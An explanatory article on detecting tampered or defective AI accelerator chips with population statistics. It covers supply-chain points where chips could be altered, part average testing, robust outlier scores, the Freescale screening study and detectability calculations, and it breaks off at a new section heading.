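# Detecting compromised or anomalous AI accelerator chips through population statistics

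## AI accelerators, production lots and the ways a chip can be altered

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running neural networks. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia and AMD sell to data centers. Even accelerators made to the same design differ slightly in speed, power draw and leakage current, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. In population screening, an engineer measures many chips of the same design, works out the normal range of values, and sets aside any outlier, meaning a chip that lies far outside that range, even if it meets its specification. An outlier may be defective, worn, counterfeit or deliberately altered, and the engineer can seldom tell which from the measurement alone.

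For well over a decade, chip makers have used population statistics to find ordinary defects, but there is less evidence that the same methods can detect tampering. Researchers have tried them in laboratories, often on small programmable chips, and operators of AI clusters have recorded how much their accelerators vary. Nobody appears to have published a trial on deliberately altered accelerators, so conclusions about accelerators rely heavily on results from other kinds of chip.

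### From design files to the data center

Comparing chips with one another can only reveal differences among them, so it matters a great deal how many chips a single act of tampering affects. That number depends mostly on when in a chip's life the tampering happens.

An accelerator starts as design files, and the company whose name is on the chip does not write all of them. It may buy finished blocks from outside vendors, and it often sends the completed circuit description to a separate manufacturer. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues) lists the designer, the vendor of a block, the manufacturer, and anyone who intercepts the files between companies among those who could insert a malicious change, and adds that one dishonest party is often enough. A change to the shared design files goes into every chip made from them.

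The factory transfers the design to silicon through masks, glass plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. Light passes through the clear parts of a mask onto a coated wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and the factory repeats this step dozens of times, once for each mask. *Improving Electronic Sensor Reliability by Robust Outlier Screening* (Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta, 2013) describes this process for sensor chips. Each wafer carries many dies, which are individual chips before packaging, and wafers processed together form a lot. A change to a mask affects every lot made with that mask, whereas a change to the process settings for one lot affects only that lot. If a lot has 25 wafers and each yields 60 working dies, the lot produces 1,500 chips.

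Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017), in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, regard the infection of a single device as unrealistic, given how the industry makes chips. Their method therefore checks the integrity of a whole production lot rather than trying to identify individual infected chips. The assumption is reasonable for changes made inside the factory, but it is weaker after the wafer is cut into dies, because each chip can then be altered separately.

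Wafer test, also called probe, takes place before the wafer is cut into dies. Fine contacts touch the pads of each die, a tester applies electrical patterns and records voltages, currents and delays, and a program compares each reading with the specification limits. In the system that Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta describe, a die that passes gets bin number 1, and the numbers from 2 to 255 stand for different causes of failure. A dishonest person at this station could let failing dies through or falsify the records that later screening depends on, either for one die or for every die the tester handles, but could hardly change a circuit's design.

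The assembly plant then packages the good dies. A sensor die gets gold wires and a plastic shell. A data-center accelerator's package typically holds one or more processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which usually come from a different company with its own lots. If a memory supplier altered one batch, that batch might end up in accelerators from several processor lots. The packaged chips then go through final test at cold, room and hot temperatures. Some devices also go through burn-in, in which the plant tests them in a hot oven.

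Board assembly adds voltage regulators, connectors and small controllers that run their own firmware (software stored in the device). Someone at the board maker could add a part or load different firmware on a single board or across a production run. Either act can change the power and temperature readings an observer takes from outside, without changing the accelerator die.

The number of chips that can be altered falls again in transit, because someone who opens a crate can only swap or modify what is in it. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips (carried in The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Evertiq (2025) adds that some trackers were inside the servers. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings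 scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that a smuggling ring that federal investigators in Texas broke up had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments with the name of a fake company. Neither case is alleged to have involved altered chips, but both suggest that people other than the maker and customer handle accelerators in transit and choose particular shipments.

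Once the accelerators are in service, technicians replace parts and send back repaired units, usually a few at a time. A firmware update, by contrast, can change the behaviour of a whole fleet at once without anyone touching the hardware.

### Defects, wear, counterfeits and Trojans

Ordinary manufacturing defects often explain why a chip differs from others of its kind. Particles and small disturbances in the process damage dies, often in clusters on the wafer, and factory tests remove most of the damaged ones. Some flaws are latent, so the die passes every test but fails after reaching the customer. Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta analysed 289,080 dies from the chip maker Freescale, of which 205,671 had passed testing. Customers later had problems with 26 of those, about one in 7,900.

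Transistors wear and slow down over years of use. Operators expect this in old machines, and selling a worn chip is dishonest only if the dealer presents it as new. Lecomte and colleagues classify such resale as counterfeiting, along with lower-quality devices and functional copies, some of which are almost perfect. Counterfeiters generally want money and have no particular interest in what the chip computes.

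A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that leaks data, alters results or weakens security. Its trigger monitors a few signals inside the chip, or some outside condition, and activates the payload, the harmful effect, when a set condition is met. Lecomte and colleagues distinguish an explicit payload, which directly adds, removes or deactivates signals, from an implicit one, whose effect nobody can observe directly, such as a leak of secret data through variations in power consumption. Power consumption, timing and electromagnetic emissions can all act as side channels, which are physical by-products of computation that carry information about it.

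All these conditions can change the same measurement, so an engineer screening chips by speed alone cannot tell which one made a chip slow. The chip may have flawed wiring or years of earlier use, or it may be an inferior part labeled as a better one. It may also contain extra circuitry that lowers the supply voltage nearby, which slows the surrounding logic.

### Process variation and distance from the mean

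Sound, new, genuine chips also differ, because manufacturing introduces unintended physical differences that engineers call process variation. For example, a line may come out slightly narrower, or a layer slightly thicker, in one place than in another. Some of this variation is between chips, so that one die is faster throughout than its neighbour, and some is within a chip, so that one corner is faster than another.

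Lecomte and colleagues measured variation both between chips and within a chip on 24 boards, each carrying a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The FPGAs were Xilinx Spartan-3Es, which are far smaller and older than any current AI accelerator. On each chip they configured 60 ring oscillators of identical design in a six-by-ten grid. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates, here five, around which a signal keeps circulating. Its period, the time per cycle, depends on the local supply voltage and on how fast the silicon is at that spot. The period was around 6.667 nanoseconds. It differed by more than 500 picoseconds, or about 7.5 percent, between two of the chips, and by more than 200 picoseconds, or about 3 percent, among the oscillators within a single chip.

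Some of the variation within a chip also depended on the oscillator's position, which the researchers attributed to the layout of the power wiring. This part comes from the design and should recur from chip to chip. The rest is specific to each die, and any trace of tampering has to be distinguishable from it.

An engineer needs measures of a population's centre and spread to say how unusual a reading is. In an invented example, ten idle accelerators draw 97, 97, 99, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 103 and 103 watts. Their mean, the sum divided by ten, is 100 watts. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. Here the squared differences add up to 40 and average 4, so the standard deviation is 2 watts. Engineers who treat the ten as a sample from a larger population divide by nine instead of ten, which gives 2.1 watts.

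Now an eleventh chip draws 109 watts. Its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

z = (x − μ) / σ = (109 − 100) / 2 = 4.5

where x is the reading, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation of the ten reference chips. If idle power followed the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about 27 chips in 10,000 would lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean on one side or the other, and about 7 in a million more than 4.5. The specification might allow 120 watts, in which case the chip passes its test without remark. That gap is the reason why factories that screen for outliers also use limits computed from the lot. But ten chips are far too few to pin down a spread, still less to establish that the bell curve fits, and measurements from real chips often depart from it in just the far tails where outliers lie.

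### Why testing and dissection are not enough

Functional testing cannot reliably show that a chip does what its design prescribes and nothing else. It feeds the chip known inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers, which works well for faults that are always present. But a Trojan can stay dormant until its trigger condition holds, and ordinary tests may never produce that condition. If the trigger is a single value of a 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities. Even a test that activated a Trojan with an implicit payload could miss it, since the outputs would still be correct.

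Software cannot get around this problem. Warnecke and colleagues placed a backdoor entirely inside a commercial machine-learning accelerator, so checking the model would not reveal it.

The alternative is to open the chip, image it layer by layer and reconstruct the circuit. Lecomte and colleagues call this kind of reverse engineering the only technique that gives high confidence. It is slow and expensive and can destroy the chip, so an inspector can apply it to a few samples but not to every accelerator entering service. The results apply to the remaining chips only if those chips are the same as the samples. That is a fair assumption when checking for a mask change, which affects every chip made with the mask, but it is worthless when checking for a swap in transit, which may replace only some of the chips.

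There is also no agreed procedure that a buyer could order. In a 2025 survey, *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues found no comprehensive standard platform for assessing the security of accelerators, and observed that existing tools mainly address performance and general correctness. Without such a standard, population statistics are attractive because they need only non-destructive measurements, and the same measurements can be made on thousands of chips.

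### Who would screen, and with what data

Several parties have reason to look for odd accelerators, and they hold very different records.

| Party | Reason to screen | Data within reach | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Fewer failures and returns | Test readings by lot, wafer and position on the wafer | What happens to a chip after sale |
| Buyer | Assurance that the goods are new and genuine | Speed, power and temperature of its own units | Lot records, and chips that went to others |
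| Cloud operator | Reliable service, protection of customers' data | Long-running logs from thousands of accelerators | Factory test readings |
| Government | Security of its systems, control of exports | Documents it can demand, chips that cross its territory | Routine access to fleets abroad |
| Treaty inspector | Confidence in another state's declarations | Whatever measurements the host permits | Free choice of chips and tests |

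The manufacturer has far more data than any buyer could collect. Freescale's wafer-mapping system, for example, processed data for more than ten million wafers over seven years, according to Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta. But the manufacturer is also one of the parties who could have altered the design, so the best data may belong to a company that the person checking the chips does not trust.

A buyer can make one check without comparing the chip to a population. According to Islam and colleagues, Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, supports attestation, in which hardware on the die produces cryptographic proof that the chip is in a trusted state. Attestation helps detect a relabelled or substituted part, which would lack the right keys. It is much weaker evidence about extra circuitry inside a genuine chip, because the proof comes from the suspect chip itself and is produced without inspecting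 its transistors.

Governments can demand documents from a chip vendor or intervene in the chips' delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that the United States requires H200 accelerators bound for China to pass through a US testing laboratory first. The purpose is to collect a 25 percent tariff, but a laboratory with custody of the chips could in principle also measure them. Treaty inspectors remain hypothetical, and they would probably have to work with a limited sample on the premises of a host that has its own secrets to protect.

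### Public allegations about AI chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator that the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" and provide supporting documents, according to the statement in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It claimed that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. It also cited demands in the US Congress. The Independent's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* identifies a bill of May 2025, the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling and had not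 advanced by the time of the summons.

Nvidia immediately denied the charge, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). Days later, the company argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that chips should not have such controls at all, because secret access for one party is a vulnerability for everyone. A social-media account with reported links to the state broadcaster CCTV nevertheless claimed that hardware backdoors could allow a remote shutdown of the H20, according to the Vietnamese site Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

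Public reporting confirms the summons and the denial, but not the existence of a backdoor. The regulator's statement includes no measurements of an H20, and the denial comes from the company with the most to lose. Screening H20s against one another would not resolve the dispute either, because a remote shutdown function in the common design would be present in every chip, so none would stand out.

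The suspicion about the more powerful H200 is different because it concerns what might happen to finished chips in transit. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* reports that the chips come from Taiwan and that a third-party laboratory in the United States has to test them before they go on to China. In May 2026, a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah described unease in Beijing about possible tampering or hidden vulnerabilities, though its sources described the detour mainly as a legal workaround for collecting the US government's share of the revenue. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the processors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tampering during the detour could create a difference that a comparison could detect, but its user would need to obtain H200s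 that never went through the laboratory and measure both groups under the same conditions.

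## Screening chips against their own production lot

Comparing chips is fair only if they were measured under the same conditions, which is easiest to do in the factory. All the dies on a wafer go through the same process steps, and one tester usually measures them in one session. Manufacturers use these measurements for part average testing (PAT), the factory's version of population screening.

PAT is best established in the car industry, where engineers have applied it to electrical measurements for about three decades, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Part Average Tests For Auto ICs Not Good Enough*. The Automotive Electronics Council, which sets qualification standards for car components, publishes a guideline for PAT on the grounds that parts with abnormal characteristics have caused a significant share of quality and reliability problems. According to Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta,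 an electronic module in a car must have fewer than 10 defects per million and contains hundreds of components, so each component has to stay below one per million. Less critical products can do without PAT, and at Freescale 48 percent of wafers went through some form of it.

### From readings to limits

The tester first records a parameter, meaning a measured quantity such as leakage current, for every die on the wafer. The engineer leaves out the dies that failed outright, because their readings would distort the statistics, and estimates the centre and spread of the rest. The limits then lie k spreads on either side of the centre:

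upper limit = centre + k × spread

lower limit = centre − k × spread

The factory rejects any die outside these limits. Freescale normally set k to six, with the standard deviation as the spread. In a normal distribution, only about two readings in a billion lie more than six standard deviations from the mean, so a die that far out probably differs from the others for some reason besides ordinary process variation. A smaller k catches more faulty dies but also rejects more sound ones. Semiconductor Engineering's *How To Improve DPPM By 10X Without Affecting Yield* describes leakage-current screening with limits at four standard deviations. If the readings of sound dies were normally distributed, about 63 per million would fall outside those limits.

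Suppose a specification allows any value from 70 to 130, and the dies on a wafer have a median of 100 and a spread of 2. Limits set six spreads from the median are 88 and 112. A chip that reads 115 is well within its specification, but the factory rejects it because it lies 7.5 spreads from the median. A tutorial hosted by the parts distributor DigiKey gives a similar example, in which the data sheet guarantees at least 40 volts and the six-sigma limits are 46 and 54 volts. A part that measures 43 volts is good enough for an ordinary customer but fails the automotive grade.

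The factory throws away parts like these, even though they may be sound, because replacing a faulty one in a customer's car would cost far more.

### Static and dynamic limits

An engineer calculates static limits once from a reasonable amount of earlier production and writes them into the test program, so they stay the same from wafer to wafer. Dynamic limits are recalculated for each wafer or lot. Carl Moore of yieldHUB, which sells software for analysing test data, told Semiconductor Engineering that the readings on a wafer are often much more tightly grouped than those of a whole lot or several lots, so a chip that is an outlier on its own wafer may not stand out in the larger population.

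Suppose the centres of different wafers range from 94 to 106 and the spread within each wafer is 1. Static limits have to cover all of these wafers, so they accept a reading of 106. On a wafer centred at 94, a die that reads 106 is 12 spreads from the centre, and dynamic limits of 88 and 100 would reject it. Static limits can also reject good chips when a sound wafer lies near the edge of the permitted range. yieldWerx's *Ultimate Guide to Outlier Detection Using Part Average Testing* cites a case study by the test-equipment maker Keysight in which dynamic limits reduced false rejections by more than 2 percent, though both companies sell products for this work.

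Manufacturers use "dynamic" to mean different things. Freescale calculated the limits from a single wafer. In the procedure on DigiKey's site, the factory adds data from the good dies in each new lot to its records of earlier lots and calculates the limits from all the data. This gives a much larger population but also includes some of the variation between lots that a single-wafer calculation avoids.

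Dynamic limits, which are calculated from the wafer being tested, could miss tampering that altered every die on that wafer in the same way, because the limits would shift with the readings. Static limits from earlier, trusted production could reveal the change if it was larger than the normal drift between wafers. Factories generally prefer dynamic limits because they are looking for individual bad dies.

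### Why the mean and standard deviation are not enough

An extreme reading shifts the mean and increases the standard deviation that the engineer uses to judge it. In the earlier example of ten idle accelerators, an eleventh that drew 109 watts was 4.5 standard deviations above the mean of the others. That calculation left out the suspect chip, but a factory does not know in advance which chip to leave out. With all eleven chips included, the mean rises to 100.8 watts and the standard deviation to 3.4, so the suspect is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

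In a small sample there is even a maximum possible distance. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, illustrate it with n readings, of which all but one equal x and the last is x + ny. The mean is then x + y and the standard deviation is y√n, so the distance of the odd reading from the mean, in standard deviations, is

z = (ny − y) / (y√n) = (n − 1) / √n

The y cancels out, so the result is the same however extreme the odd reading is. Shiffler proved in 1988 that no reading in a sample of n can be more than this many standard deviations from the mean. For ten readings the maximum is 2.85, so a rule that flags readings beyond three standard deviations can never flag one. PAT's six-sigma limits have the same problem with fewer than 38 readings, since the maximum is 5.92 for 37 readings and just over 6 for 38.

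Several outliers are even harder to detect than one, because each inflates the standard deviation the engineer uses to judge the others. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The two large numbers are obvious outliers, but they lie only 1.87 and 1.91 standard deviations from the mean.

Robust statistics, which are estimates of centre and spread that a few extreme values hardly move, avoid this. The median can replace the mean. For the spread, Iglewicz and Hoaglin use the median absolute deviation (MAD): the engineer finds how far each reading lies from the median and takes the median of those distances. Nearly half the readings can become arbitrarily large before either estimate does, whereas a single reading is enough to ruin the mean or the standard deviation. The modified score is

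M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

In a normal distribution the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so the factor puts M in units of standard deviations. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging readings with scores above 3.5 in either direction. Their two outliers score 25.9 and 26.3, and the 109-watt accelerator scores 6.1. Small samples still need wider limits because the MAD is uncertain. In simulations, keeping the false-flag rate at the same 5 percent required a cut-off of 4.19 with ten readings and 3.60 with forty.

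The car industry's version of PAT uses percentiles instead:

upper limit = median + k × 0.43 × (99th percentile − median)

lower limit = median − k × 0.43 × (median − 1st percentile)

The 99th percentile of a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations above the median, and 1 divided by 2.33 is 0.43. Multiplying the gap between the median and the percentile by 0.43 therefore estimates one standard deviation. The gap is measured separately on each side of the median, so the limits can also fit a lopsided distribution. If the median leakage is 50 units, the 1st percentile is 43, the 99th percentile is 64 and k is 6, the limits are about 32 and 86, and the upper limit is twice as far from the median as the lower one.

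This formula is robust only when there are many readings. With 50 readings from a wafer, a common way of calculating percentiles puts the 99th about halfway between the two highest. If the highest reading is a distance d above the median, the 99th percentile is at least about d/2 above the median. Multiplying that by 6 × 0.43 puts the upper limit at least about 1.3d above the median. This is higher than the highest reading, so a lone high outlier can never fail the test.

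Freescale developed a more elaborate version, in which software checks whether the readings follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them into one. It then applies Grubbs' test repeatedly, removing the most extreme reading and recalculating the mean and standard deviation each time, until no reading lies too far from the mean. The software sets the limits using the mean and standard deviation of the remaining readings. If no transformation works, it uses the percentile formula instead.

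Grubbs' test is meant for detecting a single outlier, and other tests are preferable when there may be several, according to NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a handbook page from the US standards institute. In the example with 8.2 and 8.3, the test would stop immediately without removing either number, because neither is more than 2.29 standard deviations from the mean, the usual threshold for ten readings.

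### How few accelerator dies fit on a wafer

The small-sample problem is probably more serious for accelerators than for sensors, because accelerator dies are close to the largest that a factory can print and fewer fit on each wafer. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Feynman GPUs May Use TSMC's Advanced A16 Chip Node* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two maximum-size dies in each package and that its successor, Rubin, was to do the same.

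Cerebras, an Nvidia competitor that makes each processor from a whole wafer, calculates that a 300-millimetre wafer holds 72 complete dies the size of an H100. At the defect density Cerebras assumes, those dies would contain about 59 defects in total, and about 32 dies would have none if the defects fell at random. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* assumes half that defect density for a large consumer graphics chip and estimates 47 flawless dies and 21 with some defect. Manufacturers can often disable the damaged part of a die and sell the rest, so more dies pass than are flawless, but a die with parts disabled may not be comparable with a complete one.

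Wafers of smaller chips can hold many more devices. *Device Level Maverick Screening* (Zernig, Bluder and colleagues, 2014) studied one with 443. The table shows how population size affects six-sigma limits when the engineer uses the ordinary mean and standard deviation and includes the suspect die in both. The last column assumes a single outlier and gives its distance in standard deviations of the other dies.

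| Dies compared | Where the number comes from | Largest possible distance from the mean | True distance needed to exceed six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Flawless dies at Cerebras's defect density | 5.5 | Cannot exceed six |
| 47 | Flawless dies in the estimate by Tom's Hardware | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| 72 | All complete H100-size dies on a wafer | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 443 | The wafer that Zernig and colleagues studied | 21.0 | 6.3 |
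| 1,500 | A lot of 25 wafers with 60 working dies each | 38.7 | 6.1 |

With 47 dies, an alteration would have to move a reading more than twice as far as the nominal limit suggests. Packaging leaves even fewer units to compare. If the assembly plant paired dies from the same wafer, 72 dies would make 36 two-die accelerators, and none could exceed six standard deviations in a comparison with the others.

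An engineer can avoid this by leaving out each die in turn and comparing it with the rest, which works for a single outlier but not for several similar ones. Using the median and MAD works in both cases. But neither method removes the uncertainty of a small sample. Even if the readings follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from 49 dies has a standard error of about 10 percent. Pooling the wafers of a lot reduces that uncertainty but adds the differences between wafers that dynamic limits are supposed to exclude.

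### Comparing a die with its neighbours

Readings often change gradually across a wafer. For example, the dies at the top may all leak more than those at the bottom. This gradient widens the overall spread and makes local anomalies harder to see. The nearest-neighbour residual corrects for the gradient by subtracting the average reading of the surrounding dies from that of the die under test. The engineer then applies ordinary limits to these differences instead of the raw readings.

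In the version that Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta describe, closer dies count for more:

residual = measured value − Σ(wᵢ × xᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2λ²)

Here xᵢ is the reading of another die, dᵢ is its distance in die positions and λ controls how quickly the weight falls off with distance. λ is typically between 1.5 and 2. At λ = 1.5, a die one position away has a weight of 0.80, a die two positions away 0.41 and a die three positions away 0.14.

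On a hypothetical wafer, leakage falls steadily from 110 units at the top to 90 at the bottom. A die near the bottom reads 104, which is ordinary for the wafer as a whole. But the weighted average of its neighbours is 92, so its residual is 12. If the residuals have a spread of 1.5, that is eight spreads from zero, and the die fails a six-spread limit.

The method should work less well for accelerators, because their dies are large and neighbouring dies are far apart. Cerebras gives the H100's die area as 814 square millimetres, which would make a square die 2.9 centimetres across. A die three places away would be more than 8 centimetres away on a wafer with a radius of 15 centimetres, and process conditions may well differ over that distance. Many of the dies also lie at the wafer's edge, where they have neighbours on only some sides.

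Comparing a die with its neighbours can also help clear it of suspicion. Sabade (2004) used mainly the correlation between nearby dies to distinguish true outliers, which are defective, from apparent ones, which look defective but have no fault. A chip need not be discarded if the manufacturing process explains its unusual reading. Similarly, a high reading is weak evidence of tampering if the surrounding dies also have high readings.

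Factories also use a simpler neighbourhood rule. Because defects cluster, they reject a die that passed its tests if enough of the dies around it failed. With a threshold of 87.5 percent, they reject a die with eight neighbours if at least seven of them failed. This works for manufacturing defects, but it doesn't detect tampering unless the altered dies happen to lie among failed ones.

### What the Freescale study found

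Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta compared these methods on the Freescale data described earlier, which includes roughly 206,000 good dies and 26 that later failed. Companies rarely publish such studies because tracing each failure back to its die is expensive. For each method, the two researchers calculated how many good dies the factory would have to discard to catch 9 of the 26 failures, or 34.6 percent. If the factory rejected dies at random, it would have to discard about 34.6 percent of the good ones to catch that many.

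The table lists their results. The last two columns give them as numbers of dies and show how many of the 26 failures random rejection would catch on average at the same cost.

| Method | Good dies discarded to catch 9 failures | Number of good dies | Failures caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic limits, about 1,500 tests | 40% | 82,300 | 10.4 |
| Percentile limits, selected tests | 24% | 49,400 | 6.2 |
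| Good die among bad neighbours | 21.8% | 44,800 | 5.7 |
| Dynamic limits, selected tests | 16.9% | 34,800 | 4.4 |
| Freescale's robust limits, selected tests | 16.5% | 33,900 | 4.3 |
| Bad neighbours, selected failure types | 15.9% | 32,700 | 4.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour residuals, selected tests | 15.1% | 31,100 | 3.9 |
| Good dies around a cluster of selected failures | 14.4% | 29,600 | 3.7 |
| Dynamic limits, selected tests, test sites separated | 8.9% | 18,300 | 2.3 |

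Applied to all of the roughly 1,500 tests, dynamic limits did worse than random rejection. Many of the tests had no connection with later failures, so they removed good dies without catching more bad ones. The shortfall could easily be chance, since random rejection with the same yield loss would usually catch between 8 and 13 failures, but there is no sign that the screen was useful. Restricting it to tests that had correlated with past failures reduced the yield loss to 16.9 percent.

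The biggest further improvement came from calculating limits separately for each test site. To save time, factories often measure several chips in parallel, which *A Weighted-Bin Difference Method for Issue Site Identification* (Bruce, Farayola and colleagues, 2023) calls multi-site testing. Freescale's probe cards had up to 16 heads, and some were badly calibrated, so identical dies could give different readings depending on which head touched them. If one head reads around 100 and another around 106, each with a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is about 3.2 and the six-sigma limits are roughly 84 and 122. A die that reads 112 under the first head passes, even though it is 12 standard deviations from the other dies measured there. Using separate limits for each head reduced the share of good dies discarded to 8.9 percent. Other kinds of mixed distributions cause similar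 problems.

Robust estimation made little difference. Freescale's robust method discarded 16.5 percent of good dies, and the plain method discarded 16.9 percent. The percentile formula did worse, discarding 24 percent, which Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta attribute to its use of only three points from the distribution. The plain method probably did so well because these wafers carried many dies, so a few outliers hardly affected the standard deviation. Robust statistics could matter more for a wafer with 50 accelerator dies.

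The exact figures are uncertain because the sample is small. With nine out of 26 detected, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 20 to 55 percent, so the differences between 15.1, 16.5 and 16.9 percent are too small to rank the methods. Selecting tests by their correlation with past failures may also have made the results look better than they should, because with about 1,500 tests and so few failures, some tests would correlate with the failures by chance. Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta recommend using all known failures for the selection and do not mention checking it on a separate set of dies.

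A more basic problem for security is that all 26 failures were treated as latent defects, with no suggestion of tampering. The selected tests were useful because past failures showed which measurements mattered. There is no comparable record of tampered accelerators, and a screen tuned to defects might leave out the parameter that an alteration changes. An inspector would therefore be closer to the position of the engineer who used all 1,500 tests. Even the best method discarded about 2,000 good dies for each failure it caught. That may be acceptable for a cheap sensor, but dissecting 2,000 accelerators to find one bad one is probably impractical.

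### Several parameters at once

All the PAT methods that Freescale compared check one parameter at a time, so they miss faulty chips whose individual readings are all normal. Bergès, a quality engineer at the chip maker NXP, describes an automotive valve driver that a customer returned. The usual one-parameter analysis found nothing abnormal about it, although the data covered 745 tests on 13,000 parts.

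A chip may still stand out if the engineer considers two parameters together. Fast transistors generally leak more current than slow ones, for example, so a chip that is both slow and leaky is suspicious even if its speed and leakage are each within the normal range. The number of possible combinations is a problem, as Ken Butler, a former test systems architect at Texas Instruments, told Semiconductor Engineering. Bergès's file would have 277,140 pairs of tests to consider.

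The problem is likely to be worse for accelerators than for older car chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Part Average Testing For Chips*, Aftkhar Aslam of yieldWerx says PAT is harder with the most advanced manufacturing processes and with several dies in a package, because readings no longer follow the bell curve that once made outliers easy to find. Data-center accelerators typically use both. His company sells PAT software and so has an interest in the claim, but the claim is broadly consistent with the evidence.

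Zernig and colleagues had 577 readings of quiescent supply current, the current a chip draws when it is not switching, for each of the 443 devices on their wafer. Most of these readings were highly correlated, so they selected five and applied independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible. They then removed devices one by one, each time choosing the device whose removal brought the remaining values closest to a normal distribution. They repeated this procedure and flagged the devices removed in the same order in each run.

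One of the five sources flagged 12 devices, and all 12 failed burn-in. The other four flagged two more, one of which failed. These results come from a single wafer. The paper does not report how many unflagged devices failed burn-in, so the detection rate is unknown.

They could check each flag independently with burn-in. Burn-in would not work as a check for hardware Trojans, because an altered chip can be durable. To measure how well a screen detects tampering, researchers need chips they have altered themselves and unaltered ones for comparison.

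## How large a trace an alteration leaves

Researchers who alter chips on purpose can measure how far the alteration moves a reading. Whether a screen would catch it also depends on how much that reading varies anyway. An extra 6 watts is conspicuous if unaltered chips typically differ by 2 watts, and easy to miss if they differ by 50. Detectability expresses this as a ratio:

d = δ / σ

Here δ is the average shift the alteration causes, and σ is the standard deviation among unaltered chips. If δ is 6 watts and σ is 2 watts, d is 3.

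### From detectability to detection rate

Suppose an engineer flags every chip that reads more than k standard deviations above the mean. Altered chips are already d standard deviations above it on average, so ordinary variation has to add only the remaining k − d. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the detection rate, meaning the share of altered chips that the limit flags, is

detection rate = P(Z > k − d)

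where Z is a random value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting d to 0 gives the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered chips that the same limit flags.

If an alteration raises a chip's measurement by three standard deviations (d = 3), a six-sigma limit of the kind used for car chips catches about 0.13 percent of altered chips, because only those that were already more than three standard deviations above the mean will exceed it. A three-sigma limit catches half.

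| Detectability d | Flagged at six sigma | Flagged at four sigma | Flagged at three sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 1 in a billion | 0.003% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 50% | 84% |
| 6 | 50% | 98% | 99.9% |

A three-sigma upper limit on one parameter flags about two of 1,500 unaltered chips, few enough for an inspector to examine more closely. But if a screen applied the same limit to 100 unrelated parameters, about 13 percent of unaltered chips would exceed it on at least one.

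### Measurement noise and process variation

Some of the spread comes from the measurement itself. The temperature drifts, the supply voltage flickers, and the instrument has limited precision. This noise differs from one reading to the next, so averaging n readings divides its standard deviation by √n. Process variation is part of the chip and stays the same however often the engineer measures it. The total spread is therefore

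σ = √(σ²process + σ²noise / n)

If process variation and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 units, a single reading has a spread of 14.1 and the average of 100 readings has a spread of 10.05. More readings cannot bring the spread below 10, so in this example averaging raises d by at most 41 percent.

Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2015), in *Thoroughly analyzing the use of Ring Oscillators for on-chip Hardware Trojan detection*, measured both kinds of spread on Xilinx FPGAs. Repeated readings of an oscillator's period had a standard deviation of about 3 picoseconds when the rest of the chip was idle, and about 9 when an encryption circuit was running beside it. Averaging 100 readings would reduce these to 0.3 and 0.9 picoseconds. Switching on a block of extra logic that stood in for a Trojan lengthened the period by 5 to 8 picoseconds, a change that is easy to measure by comparing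 the same chip with the block off and on. But process variation could change the period by as much as 500 picoseconds, so someone who had measured the chip only with the block running could not have detected it.

They took these readings with an external oscilloscope that sampled 40 billion times a second. A counter inside the chip would be cheaper but far slower. They estimated that it would have to run for 133 microseconds for a 3-picosecond change to alter the count by one, and for 13 milliseconds to alter it by 100, with temperature and voltage constant throughout. They concluded that an oscillator with a counter was an inadequate sensor for this purpose.

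### An emulated Trojan on FPGA boards

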